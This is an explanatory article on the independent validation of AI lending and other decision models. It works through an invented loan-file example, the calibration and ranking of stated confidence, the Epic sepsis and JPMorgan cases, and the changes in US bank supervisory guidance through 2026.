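# Independent validation of AI decision models, and calibrating confidence when the model is hosted and cannot be inspected

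## Decision models, their owners, and what validation and confidence mean

A decision model is an AI model whose output is a decision about a case or feeds directly into one, such as whether to grant a loan, pay an insurance claim, escalate a security alert or call a patient in. Lenders used statistical models for such decisions long before language models existed. Using large language models, which produce text in reply to text, is newer, and in most cases the model belongs to another company. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed financial firms for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* and found that 63% ran internal workflows on external foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained by someone else. Many of these are hosted models, which the provider runs on its own machines. The customer sends inputs and receives outputs over a network,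 but has no access to the training data or to the weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves).

AI decision models appeal to firms mostly because they are fast. Reuters' *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes* reports that AI has shortened some of the bank's lending decisions for smaller companies from weeks to minutes. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), most AI agents at UK financial firms recommend an action, while people decide and carry it out. Fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to make high-impact decisions such as approving customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments. The survey's detailed findings rest mainly on 105 full responses, as Legal 500 points out in *AI In Financial Services* (2026), so they describe those firms and not the whole sector.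 A recommendation can still settle a case, because an officer who receives a finished file with "approve" at the top may have neither the time nor an obvious reason to start again from the documents.

### One loan file

From here on, the example is an invented bank with illustrative figures. Each month the bank sends 1,000 consumer loan files to a hosted language model. One file is from an applicant who wants to borrow $14,000 over four years, at $350 a month. The bank's software assembles the application form, three monthly payslips, recent bank statements and a credit report. It adds written instructions at the start, including the relevant part of the bank's lending policy. The policy limits total monthly debt payments, including the new loan, to 40% of regular gross monthly income, which excludes one-off bonuses.

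The reply has four parts:

- a decision: approve;
- the figures extracted from the file: monthly income $4,000, existing debt payments $1,100, new payment $350;
- a reason: debt payments would come to 36% of income, which is within the limit;
- a stated confidence of 90%, which is the probability of being right that the model writes in its answer when asked.

The bank's software can act on the model's decision at once and issue an offer. Alternatively, the bank can make a referral, which means sending the case to a person, here a lending officer, instead.

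This approval is wrong. The payslips show $3,400, $3,400 and $5,200, and the third includes a one-off bonus of $1,800. The model averaged all three to get its income figure. Debt payments are 43% of the regular $3,400 income, and at that level the policy requires the bank to decline. A reviewer would have to check the payslips to find this error, because the reply's arithmetic is correct, its reason fits the extracted figures and its decision fits the reason. In the example, 10% of the model's decisions are wrong, or 100 of the 1,000 it makes each month.

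Four parties have a stake in the file, and each sees a different part of it.

| Party | In the loan example | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company that trained the model and runs it | Weights, training data, and whatever traffic its contract with the bank allows it to keep | Whether the approval was right, or how the loan turned out |
| Model owner | The bank's consumer-lending team | Files, instructions, replies, lending policy, repayments on the loans it makes | Weights, training data, the provider's internal changes |
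| Validator | A separate team in the bank, or an outside firm | The owner's records, and the model's replies to test files of the validator's own | Weights and training data, as with the owner |
| Affected customer | The applicant | The application and the bank's letter | Instructions, extracted figures, stated confidence |

The model owner is the team or firm that builds, buys or runs the model and is answerable for its results. In the example, the bank's lending team did not build the model, but it chose the model, wrote the instructions, decides what happens to the replies, and answers for the outcome. Not all firms accept this allocation. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked who should be accountable, regulators most often named the regulated financial institution (38%), while only 18% of the industry did so. Financial firms more often preferred to settle responsibility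 case by case.

The applicant knows better than anyone what the third payslip contained, but never sees the $4,000 and has little reason to complain about an approval. If the model had understated an applicant's income and returned a decline, that applicant would have had good reason to object, but only a letter to base the objection on.

### Testing, validation, monitoring and audit

In developer testing, the people building a model check whether it performs as they intended. With a hosted model, the provider tests its general-purpose model, and the bank's lending team tests its own instructions on sample files.

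Validation assesses whether the model is fit for the bank's specific use and where its limits are. It is normally done before the model is first used. Independent validation is validation done by people who neither built the model nor gain from its approval.

Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use, because applicants, economic conditions and the hosted model itself can change after launch. In an example from outside lending, State Bank of India's control unit regularly samples cheques that AI has processed and looks for errors, according to Mint's *SBI uses AI to underwrite nearly ₹1 trillion of MSME loans* (2026).

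Auditors examine whether the testing, validation and monitoring took place and were rigorous, but they do not generally repeat the work. The boundaries between these terms vary by source. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), for instance, lists monitoring as a component of validation.

### Two standards of "right"

Approving the applicant with the bonus was wrong because it broke the bank's written policy. A lender could also judge the approval by what happened later, above all by whether the borrower defaulted (stopped repaying). The two standards can lead to different judgments of the same file. The applicant with the bonus may pay every instalment on time, while another applicant, whom the bank approved in line with its policy, may lose a job in the fifth month and default.

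The bank can quickly measure how well the model agrees with policy. Experienced underwriters reread a sample of files, apply the written rules and compare their conclusions with the model's, which gives the bank an error rate within days. This works as well for declined applications as for approved ones. But reviewers' time is expensive, and two reviewers will sometimes read the same file differently. The policy may also be a poor one, in which case a model could follow it perfectly and still approve the wrong people.

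Default is closer to what a lender ultimately cares about, but it takes months to show. Lenders never observe it for declined applicants, who have no loan to repay. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process that the system is supposed to improve.

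The resulting gap can be large. Suppose the model approves 600 of the month's 1,000 files and declines 400, the bank acts on every answer, and 30 of the 600 borrowers default within two years. If all 400 declined applicants would also have defaulted, only those 30 approvals were wrong by outcome, and the error rate is 3%. If all 400 would have repaid, the declines were also wrong, and the error rate is 43%. Both extremes are implausible, but the bank cannot tell from its repayment records alone where the true rate lies between them.

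More months of the same records would not settle it. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows a similar limit for a predictor's largest errors, whose risk can remain unresolved even with unlimited data from the same observation process. Lenders do not approve applicants at random, so the bank cannot safely assume that declined applicants would have behaved like approved ones. In the consumer-credit data behind *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), rejected applicants had higher default rates on their other credit products. Such outside records can fill part of the gap if the lender can get them.

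In the loan example, therefore, a decision is right when it agrees with the bank's written lending policy as expert reviewers apply it. The 10% error rate measures how often decisions depart from that policy, not how many borrowers will default. Likewise, a confidence of 90% next to "approve" is a stated probability that the policy requires approval. An officer in a hurry could easily mistake it for a 90% chance that the applicant will repay.

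### Confidence, calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of many answers together. The wrong approval of the applicant with the bonus, at 90% confidence, does not show that the model is badly calibrated, because a well-calibrated model is wrong on about one in ten such answers.

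Ranking ability is how well a confidence score puts right answers above wrong ones, whether or not its values are calibrated. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* describes a common measure of it for medical prediction models. Applied to the bank, this measure compares every right decision with every wrong one and gives the fraction of pairs in which the right decision has the higher score. The result is 1 if the right decision always scores higher, and 0.5 if the score does no better than chance.

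A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence scores don't separate right decisions from wrong ones. Suppose the hosted model reports 90% confidence on every one of the 1,000 files. Since 900 of the decisions are right, it is perfectly calibrated. But because every decision has the same score, a lending officer with time to reread 100 files could do no better by using the scores than by choosing files at random. For the file with the bonus, the 90% adds nothing to what the bank already knew from the overall error rate. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) write in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that a model that gives the average rate for every answer is "perfectly calibrated yet carries no information".

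Conversely, confidence figures can rank decisions perfectly and still be badly off as probabilities. Suppose the model returns 99% on each of the 900 right decisions and 95% on each of the 100 wrong ones. An officer who rereads the files marked 95% will find every error, but a manager who took that figure at face value would expect about 5 errors among those 100 files instead of 100. *Calibration*, a paper on predictive models in medicine, notes that a model can rank patients well by risk and still put the risk too high for all of them, which is a milder form of the same problem.

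A score with both properties would help the bank, even if neither is perfect. Suppose the model returns 97% on 800 files, of which 776 are right, and 62% on the other 200, of which 124 are right. Both figures match the share of decisions that are right, and the total is still 900 right and 100 wrong. But 76 of the 100 wrong decisions are now in one fifth of the files, where officers can look for them, and the remaining 800 files contain only 24. By the pairs measure (counting a tie as half), this score reaches about 0.81, against 0.5 for the model that returns 90% every time. The decisions are equally good in both cases, so the difference is only in the information about them.

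### The two problems that follow

One problem is who checks the model. To measure the 10% error rate, somebody has to reread files against the policy and count the errors. The lending team has the files and the policy, but it also chose the model and wants it to succeed. The provider knows the model far better than the bank does, but it does not know whether a given approval was right under the bank's rules.

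The other problem is deciding how much to trust any one of the model's answers. A validator may firmly establish that about 100 decisions in 1,000 are wrong without knowing which ones. To stop the loan to the applicant with the bonus, the bank needs some signal about that particular file before it sends the offer. The model's reply includes a stated confidence, but this comes from the same model that counted the bonus as regular income, and it runs on a machine that neither the bank nor its validator can inspect.

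## Why the owner's own tests are not enough

The lending team's own tests of the invented bank's hosted model are not enough, although the team is in many ways the obvious tester. The team gains if the bank approves the model. Its tests probably rest on the same assumptions as the instructions it wrote. It also cannot fairly test those instructions on any files it used to improve them. These problems have different causes, even though all three can be called "bias", and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

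### The owner gains from approval

Self-interest can distort a test without anyone cheating. Suppose the lending team runs the model on 200 files and finds that 20 decisions depart from the policy, matching the true error rate of 10% (all the bank's figures are illustrative). The team wants to launch, so it rechecks those 20 files, decides that six were close calls and marks them as right. The measured error rate drops to 7%. Each of the six changes may be defensible, but the team doesn't recheck the 180 files the model apparently got right, some of which may also be close calls.

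There is some reason to expect an honest effort from the owner, because it also suffers if its model is bad. The lending team has to answer for wrong approvals. But faster decisions show up in the first month's figures, while losses on bad loans build up over years, and by then the people who approved the model may have moved on.

JPMorgan Chase's experience in 2012 shows what can happen when a unit needs a particular answer from a model. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. Its Chief Investment Office held the portfolio under limits on value at risk, a model's estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) gives part of the US Senate staff's account of the losses, from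 the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). Analysts concluded that the existing value-at-risk model was too conservative. In late January 2012 the office hurriedly adopted a new one while it was over both its own limit and the bank-wide limit. JPMorgan did not obtain the approval it should have had from its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

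The analysts' criticism of the old model may have been valid even though they wanted a lower figure. But the bank should have worried that a unit in breach of its limit was quickly replacing the model that measured the breach.

JPMorgan's managers and risk staff routinely received reports of the breaches, but according to Naked Capitalism the bank mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. Risk staff also joined traders in criticising the risk measures as too high and proposing changes that would lower them. This is a serious objection to independent review as many firms practise it, because a separate department can still defer to the business it is supposed to check. Another review department would not have helped JPMorgan much unless its staff could have delayed the new model and had no reason to fear doing so.

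### The builder's tests share the builder's assumptions

A tester with nothing to gain can still miss an error if the test contains the same error. Suppose the lending team prepares the answer key for its test files with a spreadsheet that averages three payslips, as the model did for the applicant with the one-off bonus. The test would then mark that wrong approval as right. If this mistake causes 30 of the model's 100 wrong decisions a month, the team would measure an error rate of about 7% instead of 10%. Testing 10,000 files instead of 200 would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 7%.

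Something like this happened with a model that Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released in 2018. The model scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain what followed. Epic and University of Colorado Health reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on the pairs measure of ranking ability, usually called the area under the curve (AUC).

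In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised alerts on 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Only 183 of the 843 patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so most of its correct alerts were for patients doctors were already treating.

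In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic was not wrong, but had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently from his team. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not the definition that matters to patients or hospitals. The model also took antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that reacts to the order can look accurate in a test but add little in practice. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list the use of antibiotic orders, the non-clinical definition of sepsis and poor transfer between hospitals as possible reasons why Epic's results differed from those of others. A developer that had accepted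 the antibiotic input and the sepsis definition when building the model had little reason to question them when testing it.

Epic issued a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that hospitals can tune on their own records. This time the outside results were close to the developer's. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group around Boston, without showing the scores to clinicians (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026).

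| Version | AUC reported by Epic | AUC found by others |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.76 to 0.83 (with University of Colorado Health) | 0.63 at Michigan (Wong and colleagues, 2021); 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems (Wong and colleagues, 2026) |
| Second | 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites | 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems (Wong and colleagues, 2026); 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 at one group, depending on the definition of sepsis (Dutta and colleagues) |

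Developers' figures are therefore not always inflated. But a hospital that had only Epic's two sets of figures, both respectable, could not have known that results in Michigan would be far worse than the earlier set, while the later set would be confirmed.

The outside results also have weaknesses. The four health systems in the 2026 study had already switched to the second version, and its alerts may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that then counted as evidence of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the accuracy, although sepsis rates at the sites did not change noticeably after the switch. They tested the model separately from Epic but followed its advice to disregard scores from the first hour when a patient had no blood count yet, which removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. A hospital that read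 only the AUC would not know how many of its patients the figure left out.

Dutta and colleagues tested one model on one set of patients and found that its AUC varied by 0.09 depending on how sepsis was defined. A bank has the same problem with "income", because someone must decide before testing whether overtime, bonuses and a second job count. If only the lending team decides, the test cannot reveal that the team has misread its own policy.

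### Test files wear out

Even a disinterested team that understands the policy correctly can fool itself by reusing the same test files too often. Suppose the lending team writes 20 versions of the instructions and tries each on the same 200 files. For simplicity, assume that each version would get 90% of decisions right in the long run.

On 200 files, each version will make 20 errors on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of the square root of 200 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 4.2 errors. One version might make 16 errors and another 25 by chance, though neither is better. The team keeps the version with the fewest errors. If the versions err independently, the best of the 20 will make about 12.5 errors on average, for a measured accuracy of just under 94%.

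So the team would report an error rate of about 6% and expect about 62 wrong decisions among the month's 1,000, but get 100. The reported rate is too low because the team chose the highest of the 20 results, even though nobody lied and each result was a fair measurement when the team made it.

A few things change the size of the effect:

- Versions of the same instructions tend to fail on the same difficult files, which leaves less for chance to separate. If their error counts have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement falls from almost 4 percentage points to a little under 3.
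- More files help. With 2,000 instead of 200, the best of 20 independent versions would score a little over 91%.
- If some versions really are better, choosing the top one brings a real gain as well, but its score will usually still be too flattering.

The fix is to run the chosen version once on files that were not used to choose it. On 200 new files, its expected accuracy is 90%, give or take about 2 points due to chance. The lending team could do this itself by setting aside 200 files at the start.

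This makes overuse of the test files the weakest of the three arguments for bringing in other people. The paper *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* goes further and criticises journals that refuse to publish a new medical model unless someone has tested it on outside data. It argues that such rules can push researchers into small or unrepresentative tests that mislead, and that an immediate outside test may be unnecessary if the original data were large and representative and the developers tested properly within them. The argument is sound if those conditions are met, but a reader of the lending team's report has to take them on trust. The team may say that it opened the locked files only once, but a disappointing first result would give it a reason to adjust the instructions and open them again.

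### Three kinds of independence

Software engineers have had to define independence more carefully than most, because they test systems that can kill people. IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers both validation and verification, which means checking whether a product meets its specification. An annex to the IEEE (2005) edition divides independence into technical, managerial and financial kinds. The IEEE (2025) edition has since replaced that one and covers hardware and whole systems as well as software.

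| Kind | What the 2005 text asks for | Problem it addresses | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Testers who took no part in development, form their own view of the problem and use their own tools, or first check any they share | Shared assumptions | The validator works out income from the payslips and the written policy, without the lending team's spreadsheet |
| Managerial | A separate organisation that chooses what to test, how and when, and reports without the developer's permission | The owner's gain from approval | The validator picks the files, and senior management gets the findings at the same time as the lending team |
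| Financial | A budget that the developer does not control | The owner's gain from approval | The lending team cannot end an awkward review by cutting its hours |

None of the three kinds of independence directly addresses the problem of test files that the owner has already used in development. Technical independence helps if the validator draws its own cases, but only until the owner sees them. IEEE describes one arrangement in which reviewers work alongside the developers and give them rapid feedback. This helps fix faults early, but it also turns the reviewers' cases into development cases. Once the lending team has rewritten its instructions to handle 15 files that the validator flagged, success on those files is weak evidence of how the model will handle next month's applicants. A validator who wants to give useful feedback and also measure the result needs a second batch of cases that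 the owner has not seen.

A firm can have one kind of independence without the others. If the lending team hires an outside consultancy from its own budget, the consultants may read the policy without the team's assumptions, but they know the team will decide whether to hire them again. A team inside the bank with a protected budget may be free to object, but its members may have learned to calculate income from the same training manual as the lenders. In the Epic case, the researchers were outside the vendor but tested the model on patients at their own health system, and a hospital that has bought a model can have its own reasons to want good results.

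Outsiders know less about the model, and IEEE names access to staff who know the system as the main benefit of keeping the review in-house. At the bank, a validator might mistake regular overtime for a one-off bonus and mark correct approvals as errors. The lending team should have the chance to point this out. This is safer if the validator has already written down its answers, and if both sides record every answer that changes and why, so that a run of changes in the model's favour is visible. The owner's advantage is also smaller than usual with a hosted model, because the lending team cannot see inside it either.

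According to NASA's guidance on software assurance, its independent reviewers found problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. This evidence deserves somewhat less weight because it comes from the review programme, which has an interest in showing its worth.

Review is also slow and expensive. If an experienced underwriter needs half an hour to reread a file, 200 files take 100 hours, or 200 hours with two readers per file. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, observed that tight deadlines and budgets can lead managers to cut independent review of software just when large changes make it more necessary. Delay can also do harm. The second version of Epic's model performed better than the first at all four health systems in the 2026 study, so a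 hospital that delayed the new version for a long review would have kept using the worse one.

IEEE matches the degree of independence to the stakes. It grades software by the consequences of failure and how likely they are, and says that regulations generally require full independence of all three kinds only at the top grade, which covers loss of life and major financial or social loss. A bank could similarly require a full outside test for a model that declines applicants on its own and a lighter one for a model that sorts incoming documents.

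### New people or new cases?

Most evidence for independent validation comes from tests that changed both the testers and the cases. When a model does worse in such a test, the cause could be that the new testers are unbiased or that the patients are different, but advocates of independence tend to attribute the whole drop to the testers' lack of bias.

Medical research offers the best chance of separating the two, because it has produced many models and published many re-tests. *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 127 newly published models that predict patients' risks. Researchers had re-tested only 32 of them on outside data, including 22 that entirely different authors had re-tested. AUC fell by a median of 0.04 when the re-testers included some of the original authors and by 0.05 when they did not. It fell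 by at least 0.03 in 19 of the re-tested models and rose by that much in none.

Re-tests that involved the developers still showed most of the decline. If developers' self-interest explained most of it, these re-tests should have shown little. The remaining difference of 0.01 is too small to support a conclusion, especially as the two kinds of re-test may not have covered the same models.

A larger review, *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021), looked for outside tests of 1,382 heart and circulation models. It found 2,030 tests, but 58% of the models had none. On outside data, the median loss was 11% of a model's ranking ability above chance. By this measure, a fall in AUC from 0.80 to 0.77 is a 10% loss. Clinicians also rated how closely the patients in each test resembled those behind the original model, for example in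 where and when they were treated. The median loss was 3.7% for closely related patients, 9.0% for related ones and 17.2% for distantly related ones.

The evidence that the testers also mattered is weaker. Performance dropped 9.8 percentage points less on this scale in tests that developers published in the same article as the model than in tests by unconnected authors, but developers may also test on more closely related patients. When Wessler and colleagues adjusted for that and for other differences between the studies, the gap shrank to 5.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 11.9. After the same adjustment, performance dropped 9.8 points more in distantly related patients than in closely related ones, with an interval from 0.8 to 18.8.

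The interval includes zero, but it is also compatible with an effect as large as that of unfamiliar patients, so it does not prove that the testers make no difference. The review supports the claim that new settings lower performance, while a separate effect of new testers is plausible but unproven. Outside researchers could also be biased toward reporting failures, which they may find more interesting to publish than confirmations. A cleaner experiment, which neither review contains, would give the developers and outsiders the same model and the same fresh cases, then compare their reports.

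Both reviews also measured ranking ability against whatever outcome each study had chosen, so they are poorly suited to detecting mistakes in the definition of a right answer, such as Epic's billing codes or the bank's payslip spreadsheet. They also cannot show how often a firm's managers read a critical report and launched the model anyway.

One outside test is not enough either, because results can vary widely between tests. Across 94 tests of the Logistic EuroSCORE, a heart-surgery risk score, the AUC ranged from 0.48, slightly worse than chance, to 0.90. The second Epic model caught 60% of sepsis cases at a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's alert threshold could get very different results from the same software.

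For the bank, this evidence favours spending the first validation hours on recent files that the lending team has never used, from the branches and types of applicant that the model will face. A loan model that works well for salaried employees may do badly when the bank starts lending to people with seasonal jobs, whoever runs the test. The case for using separate validators rests more on reasoning and on episodes such as Epic and JPMorgan than on a measured effect. They are most useful for deciding what counts as a right answer and for reporting a bad result to someone who can stop the launch, since fresh files cannot help with either. Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for criticism backed by that kind of authority.

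## What bank supervisors ask for, and where generative models stand

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, defined effective challenge in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. In April 2026 the two agencies and a third replaced it with looser guidance that excludes generative AI, meaning AI that produces text or other content, so the new guidance doesn't cover the invented bank's hosted model. In November the OCC published a framework that does address generative models, but only as an aid for examiners, the officials who inspect banks.

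### The 2011 guidance

Earlier guidance had concentrated on validation. In 2011 the agencies added advice on how banks should develop, use and govern models, and made effective challenge a guiding principle. By this they meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. These people need an incentive to look for faults, the competence to find them, and enough influence that managers will act. As evidence of influence, the agencies suggested looking for cases in which a bank had changed a model, or its use, because of validation.

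The agencies wrote that validators should generally be people who are not responsible for developing or using the model and have no stake in whether it passes. The invented bank's lending team meets neither condition. The agencies saw independence as a way to get the incentives right, and wanted banks and examiners to judge it by actions and outcomes. They did not insist on a separate department, and developers and users could even do part of the validation, as long as an independent party reviewed their work critically and did further checks.

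The agencies also said that a bank should not rely on a model's users to challenge it, because users focus mostly on what affects their own results and are less likely to question an outcome that benefits them. A lending team with a volume target would probably notice a run of wrong declines sooner than wrong approvals like the one for the applicant with the bonus.

All this applied to "models", which the agencies defined as quantitative methods that use statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be qualitative or based on expert judgement, as long as the output was quantitative. A credit score that estimates the chance of default clearly qualifies. A language model that reads payslips and returns "approve" is harder to classify, because its extracted figures and stated confidence are numbers but its decision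 is not. In a footnote, the agencies asked banks to keep rigorous controls on more qualitative approaches that fell outside the definition.

The text was guidance, not law, but it contained what the agencies called supervisory expectations, and they said all banks should confirm that their practices conformed to its principles. Less than ten months later, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office rushed its new value-at-risk model into use without effective challenge, despite the clear written standard.

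### What changed in April 2026

The OCC had already begun to relax its approach. In October 2025 it announced that it would no longer give a bank negative feedback solely for the frequency or scope of its model validation, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025). The announcement was part of a package for community banks, which the OCC defines as banks with less than $30 billion in assets.

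On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance for banks of all kinds. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2, and the OCC's is Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). In the bulletin, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook.

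The Federal Reserve's text keeps the concept of effective challenge, describing it as the work of experts who know enough to criticise a model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have the standing to effect change. These qualities are close to the competence, incentives and influence described in the 2011 guidance. The agencies have made larger changes to what they want banks to do about them.

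| Matter | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally people who neither develop nor use the model and have no stake in the result | People with technical knowledge and modelling expertise; effective challenge also takes enough independence to stay objective |
| How often | The bank should review each model at least once a year | Timing depends on the model's purpose, method, changes and data |
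| Serious faults | The bank should bar the model or restrict it tightly until it resolves them | Validation clarifies whether corrective action may be warranted |
| Vendor's model | The bank should require development evidence and test results from the vendor, and validate its own use | Sound practice is to understand the model's design, data and performance, validate it and monitor it |
| Departure from the text | The agencies expected all banks to conform, in proportion to their use of models | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

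In a new sentence, the agencies wrote that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure". A bank could take this as permission to let its validators report to the head of lending. The change is smaller than it looks, because the agencies had also told readers in 2011 to judge independence by actions and outcomes. The example of JPMorgan's risk staff, who sided with the traders, supports judging validation by the review itself rather than by organizational structure.

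But examiners can check an organisation chart more easily than they can check rigour. They can quickly find out who sets the validators' pay, whereas judging whether the validators challenged the model hard enough would require redoing some of the work. The agencies did keep a warning about conflicts of interest, citing incentives that diverge between reporting lines, such as those of development and validation groups.

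Banks also now have more room to use a model before validation is complete. Validation still generally comes first, but the agencies accept that an urgent business need may require earlier use. In that case, the bank should tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider monitoring the model more closely or limiting its use. The 2011 text allowed early use mainly where a lack of data or similar limits made full validation infeasible, and it let control staff grant temporary exceptions. A bank can claim urgency more easily than a lack of data, and JPMorgan's trading unit could have done so sincerely.

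The agencies acknowledge that when a bank buys a model from a vendor, it may not receive the code, data or methodology it would have for its own model. They still hold that the same principles apply, and that people inside or outside the bank can validate the model. The vendor's own tests therefore do not replace the bank's.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank if its models are unusually numerous or complex, or if it does business outside traditional community banking. A $5 billion bank that uses a model to decide most of its consumer loan applications might be an example, although the agencies give no test for deciding which smaller banks the guidance is relevant to.

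### How far "required" is still the right word

US supervisors do not require independent validation under this guidance. The agencies state that it contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Even if the guidance covered the invented bank's hosted model, an examiner could not criticise the bank for departing from the guidance by never having the model independently tested.

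In a footnote, the agencies add that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. KPMG reads the text the same way and expects criticism only where weak risk management is linked to such a violation or practice. Suppose the bank approves hundreds of loans that its own policy forbids because nobody has compared the model's income figures with the payslips. Examiners could then treat the lack of checking as part of an unsafe lending practice, but they would need to show more than a missing validation report.

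Validation can still be required in some cases. Binding rules can require it, and in 2011 the agencies pointed to such requirements in the capital rules for certain large banks. A bank's board can also require independent validation in its own policy. Other laws apply regardless of how a bank tests its models. For instance, a US lender must give a declined applicant its reasons. If a bank cites excessive debt because its model misread a payslip, it may have given a false reason.

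### Two exclusions

The April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI (agentic systems take actions with some autonomy) in its third footnote. The agencies excluded these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They say a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The guidance does apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

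As a result, two systems that make the same decision can get different treatment. The principles of effective challenge and validation would apply if the invented bank used a statistical scorecard to approve or decline its 1,000 monthly files, but not if it replaced the scorecard with a hosted language model. The applicants, the lending policy and the harm from a wrong decision would be the same in both cases.

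Simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, is also outside the definition of a model. So are deterministic rule-based processes and software, if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies their design or use. A program that adds an applicant's monthly debt payments, divides by regular income and compares the result with the policy's 40% limit would probably qualify for this exclusion. A program that flags incomes unusually far from a statistical prediction probably would not, even if it is deterministic and always gives the same verdict on the same file. The 40% rule is debatable too, since a bank may have chosen that limit from an economic analysis of what borrowers can afford.

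The agencies excluded generative AI because it is new and changing, and simple rules because they contain no theory whose assumptions a model validator could question. But a rule can still be wrong, as the lending team's payslip spreadsheet was. In 2011 the agencies warned that spreadsheets and similar user-written programs were particularly prone to model risk. They may have meant more elaborate spreadsheets, but a bank that stops checking a calculation because it is not a "model" has misunderstood the exclusion's purpose.

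Together, the exclusions can leave a whole decision process outside the guidance. If the invented bank combines its hosted model with a simple program that recalculates the debt ratio, neither part is a "model" under SR 26-2.

The agencies presented the treatment of AI as unfinished. In April they promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI, which would gather comments but not impose rules. The request was still only a plan in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report. No joint request appears to have followed by the end of November 2026. The FDIC's separate request for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology, reported in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*,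 does mention agentic AI.

Meanwhile, unnamed sources told Reuters that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, and were relying on existing frameworks for model risk, outside suppliers and consumer protection. By October they were also asking how banks monitor, approve and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

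### The OCC's framework for examiners

*Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's Bulletin 2026-54 of 4 November, introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that, following an executive order, US federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they previously called artificial intelligence. The framework mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out.

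The OCC's supervisory framework (2026) has 16 components, including separate ones for extensions of model risk management, vendors, testing, and internal audit and independent challenge. The idea of outside criticism has therefore carried over to generative models, but its legal weight has not increased. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC sets no new expectations for banks and does not expect them to assess themselves against the document. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) says that departing from the framework does not by itself justify a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank must fix a problem.

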